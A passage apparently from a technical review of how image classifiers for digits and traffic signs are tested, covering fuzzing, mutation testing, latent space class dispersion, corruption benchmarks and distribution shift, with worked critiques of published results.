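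Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, avoid the question by counting any change in the network's answer as a failure. They state that this measures how stable the answers are, not whether they are correct. Their program, BayesWarp, finds the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer and changes only those, using a statistical model to predict which change to try next. BayesWarp started from 100 correctly classified training images per dataset and made as many as 10,000 changes to each.

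On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it changed the network's answer for every seed. On MNIST with LeNet-5, it succeeded for only 33 to 49 percent of the digits, depending on the version. Digits thus seem fairly hard to disturb with local changes, although the fuzzer found corner cases for most of them using fog and blur. The fuzzer may have done better partly because it did not limit how far an image could move from the original. Vekariya and colleagues deliberately set no limit because fog and blur change nearly every pixel, so a strict limit would exclude them.

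Duan and colleagues also checked that their altered images stayed similar to the originals by comparing the vectors that a large image model produced for each picture. The typical similarity on MNIST was about 0.90 out of 1. This suggests that the images look similar overall, but a 4 with a closed top differs from the original 4 in only a few pixels and might still score high.

*FuzzInsight* gives examples that are clearly fair, such as an SVHN 6 that the network reads as a 5 after an automatic contrast adjustment, though anyone can see it is a 6. It leaves the validity assessment to its online materials. The four datasets together have about 1.5 million corner cases. One reader would need 27 eight-hour days to check them all at two digits per second, the speed a person at NIST managed in 1992. A random sample of 1,000 would take under ten minutes at that speed and would give the share of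 unreadable or mislabelled images to within about 3 percentage points.

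## Measuring a test set by injected faults and by dispersion

A fuzzer searches for faults a network already has, whereas in mutation testing the tester adds the faults and so knows what a good test set should find. Training many faulty networks is slow, so in 2025 Vekariya and colleagues proposed latent space class dispersion (LSCD) as a substitute that takes less computation. Their evidence comes from MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, and it is weaker than a reader would expect from the headline correlation of 0.87.

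### Faults before and after training

*DeepMutation* (2018) proposed two ways of making a mutant and tried them on MNIST and CIFAR-10:

- Before training, the tester changes the training data or the training program, for example by giving some images wrong labels, removing images or taking out a layer. A new network then trains under those conditions.
- After training, the tester edits the finished network, for example by adding random noise to some weights, setting a neuron's output to zero or swapping two neurons in a layer.

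Editing a trained network is much faster than training one on a faulty set-up. In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) timed both methods on a LeNet-5 for MNIST. The analysis took 49 minutes with edited networks and more than 123 hours with networks trained on faulty set-ups. But edits don't imitate the mistakes people make when they train a network.

For *DeepCrime* (2021), Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella took their faults from three earlier studies of developers' mistakes. They derived 35 kinds of fault and built a tool that injects 24 of them. They left out mistakes that crash the program, because any test would reveal those.

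Training is random, so a network and its mutant will give somewhat different answers even if the fault does nothing. DeepCrime therefore trains each 20 times and counts the mutant as detected if their accuracies on the test set differ significantly (p < 0.05) and by at least half a standard deviation. If the accuracy of an MNIST network varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, an average difference of about 0.03 points, or three test images, would be enough.

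Most faults vary in severity, and DeepCrime searches for the mildest setting detectable with a given set of images. For each kind of fault, Humbatova and colleagues define the mutation score as the share of settings detectable with the training images that are also detectable with the test images. In their example, the fault is deleting training data. Deletions of 5 to 99 percent are detectable with the training images and deletions of 25 to 99 percent with the test images, so the score is 0.74/0.94, or 0.79. The overall score is the average over the kinds of fault. *DeepMetis* (2021) generates extra test images meant to raise it.

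For MNIST, Humbatova and colleagues tried 217 settings with 20 runs each, training 4,340 networks in total. The official test set scored 1.00, the maximum. A weaker set, the 4,813 test images on which the network was completely confident, scored 0.12. The score can therefore distinguish a thorough test set from a very easy one.

However, the score of 1.00 excludes eight kinds of fault that Humbatova and colleagues dropped on MNIST because 20 runs did not reliably show whether the images detected them. The score also compares the test set with the training set. If neither set has any barred sevens, the test set can still score 1.00 while missing a fault that affects only barred sevens. Of the 75 detectable mutants, 38 were redundant because they were so easy to detect that any images exposing some subtler mutant would expose them too.

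### How closely mutants resemble real mistakes

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared mutants with 86 real faults from public collections, 19 in training data and 67 in training programs. Each fault came with a repaired version, which they mutated with DeepCrime and with DeepMutation++, a tool that edits trained networks. They trained everything five times. For each test image, they counted how often the repaired network got it right while the mutant or the faulty network got it wrong.

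Suppose a mutant fails in this way on three test images in 100, 40 and 0 percent of runs, and the real fault does so in 80, 20 and 100 percent. The overlap is the sum of the smaller figures, 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.0. Ahmed and colleagues compute two numbers from it:

- Coupling strength divides the overlap by the mutant's total: 1.0/1.4 = 0.71. It is high if images that expose the mutant also expose the real fault.
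- Behavioural similarity divides it by the sum of the larger figures: 1.0/(1.0 + 0.4 + 1.0) = 0.42. It is high only if the two fail on the same images about equally often.

Mutants made before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. Both advantages were statistically significant, although Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in favour of these mutants. Coupling is also a lenient measure, because if a real fault makes a network get nearly everything wrong, almost any mutant will have a coupling strength near 1.

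Median similarity was low, ranging from about 0.15 to 0.25 for the individual kinds of fault injected before training and staying below 0.20 for edited networks. Faults injected before training are more realistic, but a typical one still causes failures on rather different images from the real fault it represents. One reason may be that DeepCrime changes one thing at a time, such as the activation function or the loss function, while a single real fault can involve several changes, as *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out. Applying DeepCrime repeatedly might reproduce some of these combined faults.

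Ahmed and colleagues found that, for two of the data faults, accuracies were so saturated that DeepCrime's statistical test could not distinguish the mutants from the original model. DeepCrime therefore discarded many mutants that might have been useful.

### Several scores for one test set

Researchers compute the mutation score in different ways, and the choice can matter more than the choice of mutants. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example with four test digits, 3, 5, 3 and 7, all of which the original network reads correctly. One mutant misreads the first 3 and the 5. Another misreads all four. Three common formulas give very different results:

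| What the score measures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mutants that misread at least one image | 2/2 | 100% |
| Share of classes with a misread image, over all mutants | (2 + 3)/(2 × 10) | 25% |
| Average share of images on which mutant and original disagree | (2/4 + 4/4)/2 | 75% |

*DeepMutation* introduced the class-based score, which reaches 100 percent only if every mutant misclassifies at least one test image from every class.

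The disagreement score has a different weakness, because it doesn't depend on whether the original network was right. If an image is unreadable, both networks are guessing and will often guess differently. This raises the score, so a test set of random noise could get a very high one. The other two formulas count an image only if the original network classified it correctly.

Humbatova and colleagues ran DeepMutation++ on the same two MNIST test sets and got 0.059 for the official set and 0.051 for the easy one, compared with 1.00 and 0.12 for DeepCrime. They attribute DeepCrime's wider gap to its faults being realistic and acting during training. But some of the difference may come from how the scores are calculated, because they averaged the DeepMutation++ score over single images, while DeepCrime's score depends on the test set as a whole.

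Vekariya and colleagues also used disagreement, but scored each mutant separately. If m is the original network, m′ a mutant and T the test set, the score is the fraction of images t in T for which m(t) ≠ m′(t).

### Latent space class dispersion

LSCD needs no mutants. It takes these steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the vector that a late layer produces for each. Vekariya and colleagues used the last layer, whose outputs are the scores for the classes, so a vector has 10 numbers for digits and 43 for signs.
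2. For each class, average the vectors of its training images. This gives the centre cᵢ of class i.
3. For each test image, compute the Euclidean distance from its vector to the centre of its true class.
4. Average the distances within each class, then average the class averages.

Suppose a network knows only 1s and 7s, so that each vector has two numbers, the score for 1 and the score for 7. The training 1s are at (8, 0) and (12, 0), with their centre at (10, 0). The training 7s are at (0, 8) and (0, 12), with their centre at (0, 10). Every training image is 2 away from its centre, so the LSCD of the training set is 2. The test set has four images:

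| Test image | True digit | Vector | Network's answer | Distance to true centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (9, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | 1 | (4, 5) | 7 | 7.8 |
| C | 1 | (22, 0) | 1 | 12.0 |
| D | 7 | (0, 13) | 7 | 3.0 |

The 1s average 7.1 and the only 7 has 3.0, so the LSCD of the test set is (7.1 + 3.0)/2, or about 5.0.

Distance-based surprise, by contrast, starts from the class the network predicts and finds the nearest training images. Vekariya and colleagues argue that this is why surprise fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. They also argue that in a well-trained network a correctly classified image is always closer to the centre of its true class than a misclassified one. Images B and C are a counterexample to the second claim. The network classifies C correctly with high confidence, yet C is farther from the centre than B, which it misclassifies.

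A misread image can't be close to the centre of its class. To read a 1 as a 7, the network has to give 7 at least as high a score as 1. The nearest point to (10, 0) where that happens is (5, 5), which is 7.1 away. A set of misclassified images therefore has a high LSCD partly because of how the tester chose it.

Three other properties follow from the definition:

- LSCD requires labels. Neuron coverage and surprise can help a tester decide which unlabelled images are worth labelling, but LSCD can't do this directly.
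- Every class counts equally. The smallest GTSRB class has 2 physical signs in the test set and the largest has 25, and each contributes 1/43 of the total.
- The scale depends on the network. If someone doubled every weight and bias in the last layer, all the scores would double and all the answers would stay the same, but LSCD would also double. Values for different networks are therefore hard to compare.

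### Dispersion on the three datasets

Vekariya and colleagues computed LSCD on the official test sets and on three sets of corner cases per dataset, each found by a search guided by a different coverage measure. The corner cases below come from the search guided by neuron coverage.

| | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on official test set | 98.60% | 92.83% | 99.71% |
| LSCD, training images | 25.10 | 6.08 | |
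| LSCD, official test images | 25.27 | 6.14 | 55.71 |
| LSCD, corner cases | 57.17 | 10.73 | 186.73 |
| Surprise coverage, official test images | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Surprise coverage, corner cases | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

On MNIST and SVHN, the test images are almost exactly as far from the class centres as the training images are. Vekariya and colleagues treat this as a deficiency, but it is also to be expected when both sets come from the same source. A test set with an LSCD near the training value suits estimating accuracy on more digits of the same kind, but is poorly suited to finding faults.

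LSCD can also miss a clear difference between training and test images. Xiao and colleagues found such a difference in SVHN, but the two LSCD values differ by only 1 percent. LSCD depends on the classifier's scores, and the mismatch hardly shows in those, just as it didn't show in accuracy.

Corner cases have 1.7 times the LSCD of the test images on SVHN, 2.3 times on MNIST and 3.4 times on GTSRB. Surprise coverage should also be higher for corner cases, but on SVHN it is lower, and Vekariya and colleagues suggest that unusual training images distorted it. This favours LSCD, although an error rate is simpler and also separates corner cases from ordinary images.

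LSCD is an average, so it is insensitive to rare images. If a tester swapped 100 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits for corner cases, spread evenly over the classes, LSCD would rise only from 25.27 to about 25.59, even though those 100 images might be the most valuable in the set. LSCD also ignores variety. Ten thousand copies of one hard image have the same LSCD as that image alone, which is much higher than that of the official test set, but their surprise coverage would be close to zero.

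### Why disagreement is almost the mutant's error rate

To justify LSCD as a replacement for mutation testing, Vekariya and colleagues trained 129 mutants with 15 kinds of fault. They changed between 25 and 60 percent of the labels, removed 25 to 90 percent of the training images, set the learning rate as low as 0.0001 and as high as 1, and so on. For each mutant they computed accuracy, LSCD, surprise coverage and the share of images on which it disagreed with the original. They then correlated these figures across the mutants:

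| Correlation with mutation score | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mutants | 40 | 42 | 47 | |
| LSCD | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.975 | 0.874 |
| Surprise coverage | 0.574 | 0.020 | 0.159 | 0.251 |
| Accuracy | −0.942 | −0.929 | −0.992 | −0.954 |

Vekariya and colleagues conclude that LSCD can stand in for the mutation score. The accuracy row gives reason to doubt this, because on all three datasets plain accuracy tracks the mutation score even more closely than LSCD does.

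There is a simple reason for this. Let e be the original's error rate on the test set, e′ the mutant's, and d the share of images on which they disagree. Then

|e′ − e| ≤ d ≤ e + e′

If the two networks have error rates e and e′, the share of images on which they disagree is at least |e − e′| and at most e + e′. The lower bound holds because they disagree on every image that exactly one of them gets wrong, and the share of such images is at least |e − e′|. The upper bound holds because every disagreement involves at least one error, and the share of images that at least one network gets wrong is at most e + e′.

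Therefore, d differs from e′ by at most e. On GTSRB, the original gets 0.29 percent of the official test images wrong, so a mutant with an error rate of 6 percent must disagree with it on between 5.71 and 6.29 percent of them. On a saturated test set, the mutation score is therefore almost equal to the mutant's error rate. The margin e is 1.4 points for MNIST and 7.2 for SVHN, because the SVHN network was much weaker. The correlation with accuracy is closest to −1 on GTSRB, where the margin is smallest.

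### What varies between the 129 points

If Vekariya and colleagues scored every mutant on the official test images, only the network varied between the points on a dataset's graph. The correlation of 0.87 would then mean that worse networks tend to have a larger LSCD. But LSCD is supposed to rate test sets, and a comparison on a single test set can't show whether one with a higher LSCD is better. Accuracy has an even stronger correlation, −0.954, yet low accuracy doesn't show that a test set is thorough.

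They don't make clear which images they used, however, and the figures fit the official test images less well than they first seem to. The bound limits how far the points can stray from a straight line. With e at 0.29 points, a correlation of −0.992 on GTSRB is possible only if the mutants' error rates had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points or less, but a single mutant out of 47 that had learned nothing would push it above 13. For MNIST, the limit is about 4.2 points. Some mutants had a learning rate of 1, which usually ruins training, so it would be surprising if none did badly.

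One possible explanation is that the corner cases were included, as parts of the paper suggest. Each mutant might then supply one point for the official images, with low LSCD and probably low disagreement, and one for the corner cases, with high LSCD and probably high disagreement. Two such clusters give a strong correlation for almost any quantity that differs between ordinary and badly fogged images. The test set would then at least vary, but only between two extremes, one of which consists entirely of images the original network got wrong.

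Some of the paper's p-values can't be right, so they don't resolve the question either. The paper gives a p-value of 0.00 for the correlation of 0.020 between surprise coverage and mutation score on SVHN, but with 42 mutants, a correlation at least that large would arise by chance about 90 percent of the time. It also gives a p-value of 0.03 for the correlation of 0.975, when it should be practically zero.

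A more convincing experiment would keep one network fixed, draw many test sets of the same size with different LSCD values, and count how many mutants each set detects. Until someone does this, LSCD is best seen as a fast summary of how far labelled images lie from what the network learned. Vekariya and colleagues computed LSCD for all 129 mutants in 2 minutes 45 seconds in total, while surprise coverage took about 100 minutes on several processor threads. Those times exclude recording the vectors, which both measures need.

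### Bad images that raise the score

Wrong labels are among the most effective ways to raise LSCD, so a tester who tried to maximise it would also collect images that make a test set worse. In the network that classifies only 1s and 7s, an ordinary 7 at the centre of the 7s, (0, 10), adds a distance of 0 if it is labelled correctly. If it is mislabelled as a 1, it adds 14.1, which is more than any of the four test images adds.

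Unreadable images usually raise dispersion too. If fog hides a sign completely, the network's scores have little to do with the true class, so the vector will probably lie far from that class's centre. Vekariya and colleagues screened their corner cases with an automatic validator, but it doesn't check labels, so it would accept the mislabelled 7.

The disagreement score doesn't use labels, so wrong labels don't affect it, but unreadable images raise it. Agreement between LSCD and the disagreement score on heavily altered images therefore isn't evidence that the images are fair tests. To guard against wrong labels and unreadable images, a tester could have people check the images that contribute most to LSCD. On MNIST, these would probably include some of the 15 test digits whose labels the Mechanical Turk workers rejected.

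### Predicting how many faults a test set will find

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues came closer to the experiment that LSCD needs. They kept each network fixed and varied the test set. They used seven network designs and six datasets, in eight combinations that included MNIST and SVHN but not GTSRB. Their method, TEASMA, estimates what share of a network's faults a set of images will find, before anyone has labelled the images:

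1. Collect the training images that the network gets wrong and group them into faults by visual similarity, as Zhang and colleagues did. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, this gave 307 faults.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training images, 300 for each of many sizes. For each subset, compute a mutation score and the fault detection rate, which is the share of faults with at least one image in the subset.
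3. Fit a curve that predicts the fault detection rate from the mutation score.
4. Compute the mutation score of a new set of images and read its predicted fault detection rate off the curve, with a 95 percent interval.

The mutants were edited copies of the trained network, and the score was the class-based one. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues checked the predictions on random subsets of the official test sets. Predicted and actual rates lay close to a straight line, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) of at least 0.94 for all eight combinations. The table shows the typical error of the prediction, as a root mean square, when they used the mutation score, distance-based surprise coverage or input distribution coverage:

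| Network and dataset | Test accuracy | Mutation score | Surprise coverage | Input distribution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | 96% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| LeNet-5 on SVHN | 87% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| VGG16 on SVHN | 93% | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Average of all eight | | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An error of 0.09 means that if the method predicts a set will find 70 percent of the faults, the true figure is typically between 61 and 79 percent. The mutation score is clearly the best of the three, though it took about five times as long to apply as surprise coverage. Its accuracy also suggests that mutants made by editing a network can be a good guide to how many faults a set of images will find. These mutants take little compute to make, though they don't imitate human mistakes well.

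The raw mutation score isn't enough to estimate a test set's fault detection rate. A score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of 0.2 for VGG16 on SVHN but 0.8 for a LeNet-4 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. TEASMA therefore fits a separate curve for each network.

The main doubt is whether subset size explains the results. A larger subset contains more classes, fills more surprise buckets and includes more of the network's errors, so any measure that grows with the number of images will track the fault detection rate. On the training subsets, surprise coverage, input distribution coverage and the class-based mutation score all had rank correlations of 0.98 or more with that rate, even though input distribution coverage does not use the network. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report no baseline that predicts the rate from the number of images alone. Such a baseline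 might do well, and it is hard to know how much the mutants contribute without one.

They also tried the disagreement score, averaged over the mutants, and its correlation with the fault detection rate was below 0.1 for every network. An average doesn't grow with the size of the test set, so it can't track the fault detection rate, which does. Vekariya and colleagues validated LSCD against the same kind of disagreement, and LSCD is also an average, so it would probably be just as bad at predicting how many distinct faults a set finds, although nobody seems to have tested this.

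TEASMA is hard to apply to saturated classifiers because it needs errors on the training images. The MNIST network was weak and misclassified 4 percent of its 60,000 training images, which gave about 2,400 errors to group. A network that has practically memorised its training images, as the best ones on GTSRB probably have, would leave almost no errors to group.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues computed the actual fault detection rate using only faults that at least one official test image could reveal. The full test set therefore scores 100 percent by definition, so the results do not rate the official test sets themselves either. For MNIST, they show what share of those faults a sample of, say, 500 test images would detect.

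## Accuracy on images from other sources and conditions

A sample of the official test images can reveal only the faults that appear on images from that source. To find others, researchers test the same trained classifier on different images, without retraining it, and compare its accuracy with the original result. The easiest way to get different images is to damage the official ones. The experiments below count the images that the classifier still gets right as well as its errors, which a fuzzer does not do.

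### Damaged digits

To make *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 kinds of image damage, called corruptions, and kept 15 that made networks fail in different ways. These include noise, blur, fog, a shift to one side and zigzag lines drawn over the digit. Mu and Gilmer set the strength of each so that accuracy fell but they could still read the digits, though they did not measure how well people read them.

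They tested six classifiers. Three of these had trained on adversarial images, which makes a network harder to fool with such images.

| Classifier | Original digits | Average over 15 corruptions | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 99.22% | 90.7% | shift, 56.3% |
| ABS, built from generative models | 98.99% | 81.4% | inverted stripe, 24.4% |
| Three networks trained on adversarial images | 98.40 to 98.93% | 77.5 to 80.0% | brightness, 10.4 to 44.6% |
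| Capsule network, whose neurons work in groups | 99.39% | 76.1% | fog, 16.3% |

(Mu and Gilmer's own averages are slightly higher, 91.21 percent for the simple network, because they count the original digits as a sixteenth condition.)

The simple network makes about 12 times as many errors on the corrupted digits as on the originals. Two of the 15 corruptions cause much of the drop. One shifts the digit, and the other, Canny edges, replaces it with its outline and lowers accuracy to 67.2 percent. The network averages 95.1 percent on the other 13. MNIST's makers centred every digit, so its training set has no shifted ones. Centring each digit before classifying it would avoid most of the loss from shifting.

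Training on adversarial images made the networks less accurate on nearly everything else. Brightening the digits hardly affected the simple network, which scored 97.3 percent, but one of the adversarially trained networks fell to 10.4 percent, about what guessing would give. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that found such a network learns to treat every pixel as either black or white. This works on MNIST, where few pixels are grey, but brightening probably pushes the black background past the cut-off for white.

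The fuzzing study retrained networks on altered images and tested them on the same kinds of alteration. Mu and Gilmer instead trained the simple network further on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the corruption left out rose only from 90.4 to 91.7 percent, whereas training on all 31 gave 98.0 percent. The effect varied widely between corruptions. Accuracy rose from 56 to 87 percent on shifted digits but fell from 91 to 75 percent on striped digits.

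In *RECAP*, Zhang (2026) used a different set of 15 corruptions, also called MNIST-C, at five strengths each. The paper compares networks by relative corruption error, which is the rise in a network's error rate under a corruption divided by the rise for a reference network, here AlexNet. ResNet-18 got 0.9 percent of the original digits wrong and AlexNet 2.1 percent, but ResNet-18's error rate rose almost as much as AlexNet's under corruption, with a relative corruption error of 99.9 percent averaged over the corruptions. A plain network with one hidden layer got 1.9 percent of the originals wrong, and its error rate rose only about half as much as AlexNet's.

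Zhang's own method had the smallest rise in error rate, 34.1 percent of AlexNet's, but it gets 11.7 percent of the original digits wrong. The relative measure favors such a classifier because it counts only the rise. A network that goes from 2 to 22 percent errors and one that goes from 12 to 22 read damaged digits equally well, yet the second has half the relative error.

### Damaged traffic signs

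In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on GTSRB. The larger one, pretrained on ImageNet, scored 99.0 percent on the official test images, and the smaller one, trained from scratch, scored 97.4 percent.

Their robustness score is stricter than accuracy. It covers only images that the network originally classified correctly. For a range of changes, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees, an image counts as robust only if the tester finds no change in that range that makes the network misclassify it. A score of 86.5 percent therefore means that the tester found a failing angle for 13.5 percent of these images. Accuracy at a randomly chosen angle would be higher.

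- Both networks scored at least 93.9 percent for random noise, rotation, brightness and hue. Their training had included random rotations and mild colour changes, which probably helped.
- When the tester could change a few pixels by any amount, more than a third of the images failed on the smaller network.
- When the tester could change every pixel slightly, about half of the images stayed robust on the smaller network and practically none on the larger one.
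- Both networks did much worse when parts of the sign became brighter and others darker, as happens with reflections and shadows, than when the whole image changed evenly.
- Both did very badly when the tester put a single sticker on the sign.

The network with the higher original score was thus the more fragile one when every pixel could change slightly.

Berghoff and colleagues also combined changes. One network scored 94.7 percent for shifting the sign, 93.0 percent for resizing it and 85.5 percent for both together. If the two changes caused failures independently, the combined score would be about 0.947 × 0.930, or 88.1 percent. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) measured plain accuracy under combined changes. Their LeNet-5 scored 98.4 percent on MNIST and their traffic sign network 97.6 percent on GTSRB. They darkened, blurred and overexposed the signs and imitated faults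 in video transmission. As they combined more alterations, accuracy fell further and varied more between combinations.

Testing every combination of alterations soon takes too long, since three alterations with six settings each make 216 combinations and four make 1,296. Arif and colleagues therefore ran only the tests with one or two alterations and trained a second program to predict the others. Its estimates of average accuracy over groups of combinations were off by less than 7 percent on their five tasks, and the method needed 60 to 80 percent fewer runs than testing every combination. This suggests that most of the accuracy lost when three or four alterations are combined can be predicted from pairs.

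GTSRB's images vary enough in brightness to test a classifier on a change in lighting without altering the images artificially. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that split the ten largest classes into dark and bright images, apparently training on the dark ones and testing on the bright ones. Ordinary classifiers got about 50 percent right. The experiment has no score on dark test images for comparison, but networks trained on all of GTSRB usually exceed 97 percent on the official test. The thesis describes the dark images as taken at night, but all of GTSRB's video was recorded in daytime, so they are more likely to show shaded or underexposed signs. The official training and test sets both contain dark and bright signs, so the official score can't reveal this weakness.

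### Signs from other sources

Damaged images still show the same 421 signs. Sielemann and colleagues trained the same network design on real and on computer-generated signs, and tested each trained network on all the datasets. They rendered their own dataset, Synset Signset Germany, both by tracing paths of light, which is slow, and with a faster method. The table covers the 43 classes in GTSRB.

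| Trained on | GTSRB | Signset, light paths | Signset, fast method | CATERED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| Signset, light paths | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 84.4% |
| Signset, fast method | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 84.6% |
| CATERED | 76.4% | 50.0% | 48.6% | 86.1% |

The network trained on GTSRB gets about 1 in 1,000 real signs wrong and more than 1 in 10 rendered ones. Its accuracy on the rendered signs is 9 to 12 percentage points below that of networks trained on them, and this gap is a fairer measure of its weakness than the full drop from real to rendered signs.

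Some of the gap could be due to unrealistic renderings. A network trained only on Signset got 98.3 percent on real photographs, so the renderings contain what a network needs to classify real signs. But they could also have oddities that never occur on a road. A Signset network would have learned to ignore these, but they would cause errors in a GTSRB network. The two rendering methods give a rough idea of the size of such effects, since the GTSRB network's accuracy differs by 2 points between them on the same signs in the same scenes.

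Signset also includes difficulties that are rarer in GTSRB or missing from it. A tree that can cast a shadow stands in three quarters of the scenes, many poles carry a second sign, some scenes are at night, and a generative model trained on more than 200 worn signs adds dirt and scratches. The sign designs come from the catalogue in force since 2017, seven years after GTSRB was recorded. Class sizes explain very little of the difference in score. Signset has 500 images of every class, so rare signs count for more than in GTSRB. But even if all of the network's roughly 13 GTSRB errors were in one of the smallest classes, weighting the classes equally would lower its GTSRB score by only about half a point.

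Sielemann and colleagues consider the renderings realistic enough for training, but write that test data must meet considerably higher requirements, because scores on the renderings would have to predict scores on real images not yet seen.

Sielemann and colleagues also rendered three sets of signs that differed only in motion blur and used them to test a ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB. Their statistical method could certify an accuracy of 0.90 without blur, 0.88 with medium blur and 0.84 with strong blur. The rendered signs' lack of realism may have lowered all three figures, but the blur caused the 6-point drop from the first to the last.

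Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, tested how differences in pictogram design affect classifiers. They pasted current Austrian, proposed Austrian and German versions of 24 pictograms into the same photographs and applied identical blur, rain or noise to each version, so that only the drawings differed. They trained 108 networks, half of them of a design that had reached 99.66 percent on GTSRB. The networks did poorly on drawings they had not trained on, although a driver who knows one country's signs can read the other's at once. Differences in realism can't explain this, because all the versions were equally artificial. However, each network trained on a single style, whereas carmakers usually train on signs from many countries.

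### Digits from other sources

MNIST and SVHN images differ in size, colour, background, blur and whether other digits appear nearby. A network trained only on MNIST's single pale digits on black backgrounds would probably fail on a dark house number on a white wall, and nobody could tell which difference caused the failure. A network trained on SVHN would probably do better on MNIST than an MNIST network would on SVHN, because SVHN's training images vary much more.

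The cause of a drop in accuracy is easier to identify when the datasets are similar. In Grother's 1992 experiment at NIST, a classifier trained on the census employees' digits made four times as many errors on the students' digits, although only the writers and the program that cut out the digits had changed. More recently, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a LeNet-5 that scored 98.68 percent on MNIST on a mixture of MNIST and EMNIST. If it did as well on the MNIST half as it had on MNIST, it got only about 87 percent on the EMNIST half. Both datasets come from the same forms, so, provided the EMNIST half contained only digits, differences in processing and writers were enough to raise the error rate about tenfold.

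### Images designed to fool a classifier

Fog and blur occur by chance, but an attacker can search for the change to an image that does the most harm. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared networks of three designs, trained on MNIST or on the photographs in CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks were harder to fool in every design and at nearly every stage of training. This advantage comes from the images or the task, so a defence that works on MNIST may fail on photographs.

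In *DARTS* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues printed altered road signs and filmed them from a moving car. Some of the signs were made from company logos or other harmless pictures. The researchers' own recognition system classified more than 90 percent of the altered signs as the sign they had chosen. The system discarded low-confidence answers, but it classified the altered signs with high confidence.

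This was a research system from 2018, so it is weak evidence about the sign readers in cars on sale today. Berghoff and colleagues expect carmakers' networks, which are trained with much larger resources, to be more robust on average than the two they tested. It is unclear how often such attacks would succeed against current cars. The official test score measures accuracy on signs that nobody altered on purpose, so it does not help to estimate this.

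### Whether only the intended images should count

Several of Mu and Gilmer's corruptions produce images that a machine reading digits from forms would never receive, such as an outline of a 7 or an 8 with an inverted stripe through it, so it is unfair to count failures on them against such a machine. Their average also gives each corruption the same weight, so it doesn't estimate accuracy in any real use, which depends on how common each condition is. If 5 percent of the digits were foggy and the others were like the originals, the simple network's error rate would be 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 8.32, or about 1.2 percent, compared with 0.78 percent on the official test and 9 percent averaged over all corruptions.

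The objection is strongest where people control the conditions. Berghoff and colleagues contrast traffic signs with medical images and with face recognition at borders, where operators can standardise the lighting and the camera. Nobody can do that on a road. The images a sign classifier is intended for include signs in fog, at dusk and with stickers on them, and GTSRB's test set is not a sample of those intended images either. If only intended images should count, the objection applies to the official test score as much as to scores on corrupted images.

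### Whether the original score predicts the shifted one

When several classifiers all score close to 100 percent on the official test, the best of them may not be the best in other conditions. The best one stayed the best on the 50,000 recovered MNIST digits, and the ranking hardly changed, but those digits come from the same forms as the official test. Of the six classifiers that Mu and Gilmer tested, the capsule network was the best on the original digits and the worst on average on damaged ones. Among the other five, only two swapped places.

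The newest evidence is on Tamil handwriting. *uTHCD-C* (Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash, 2026) trained nine network architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise 156 characters. It then tested them under ten corruptions at five strengths. The last column below gives the mean of the accuracies reported for the ten corruptions.

| Network | Original images | Moderate random noise | All corruptions |
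|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 97.8% | 68.8% |
| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| RegNet | 97.7% | 68.4% | 59.2% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 97.6% | 67.5% |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 11.2% | 55.6% |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 0.7% | 48.6% |
| VGG16 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 60.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 96.3% | 94.7% | 65.5% |
| SqueezeNet | 95.7% | 94.9% | 62.7% |

The original scores are within about 2 points of one another, but the averages under corruption are spread over 20 points. MnasNet scores 0.7 percent under noise, about what random guessing among 156 characters would give, yet its original score is higher than those of three networks that lost almost no accuracy. The rank correlation between the original score and the average under corruption is 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with only nine networks.

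The original scores predict little about robustness, partly because they are close together. For most of these networks, accuracy varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points between repetitions with different parts of the data, so the order at the top is partly luck. The original score would probably have predicted more if the comparison had included networks at 60 or 80 percent. Robustness also depends on the type of distortion, so one score can't track all of it. ConvNeXt was the best network under random noise but the worst at low contrast, where it scored 61.5 percent and EfficientNet scored 96.8 percent.

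Preethi and colleagues repeated the comparison with writers who were not in the training data. The two most robust and the two least robust networks stayed the same, and the weakest fell further behind. These networks were tested on Tamil characters, so the figures don't carry over to MNIST or GTSRB. But the pattern matches the capsule network's on MNIST, so a lead of a few tenths of a point on the original images is a poor reason to expect a lead on other images.

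### DeepKnowledge

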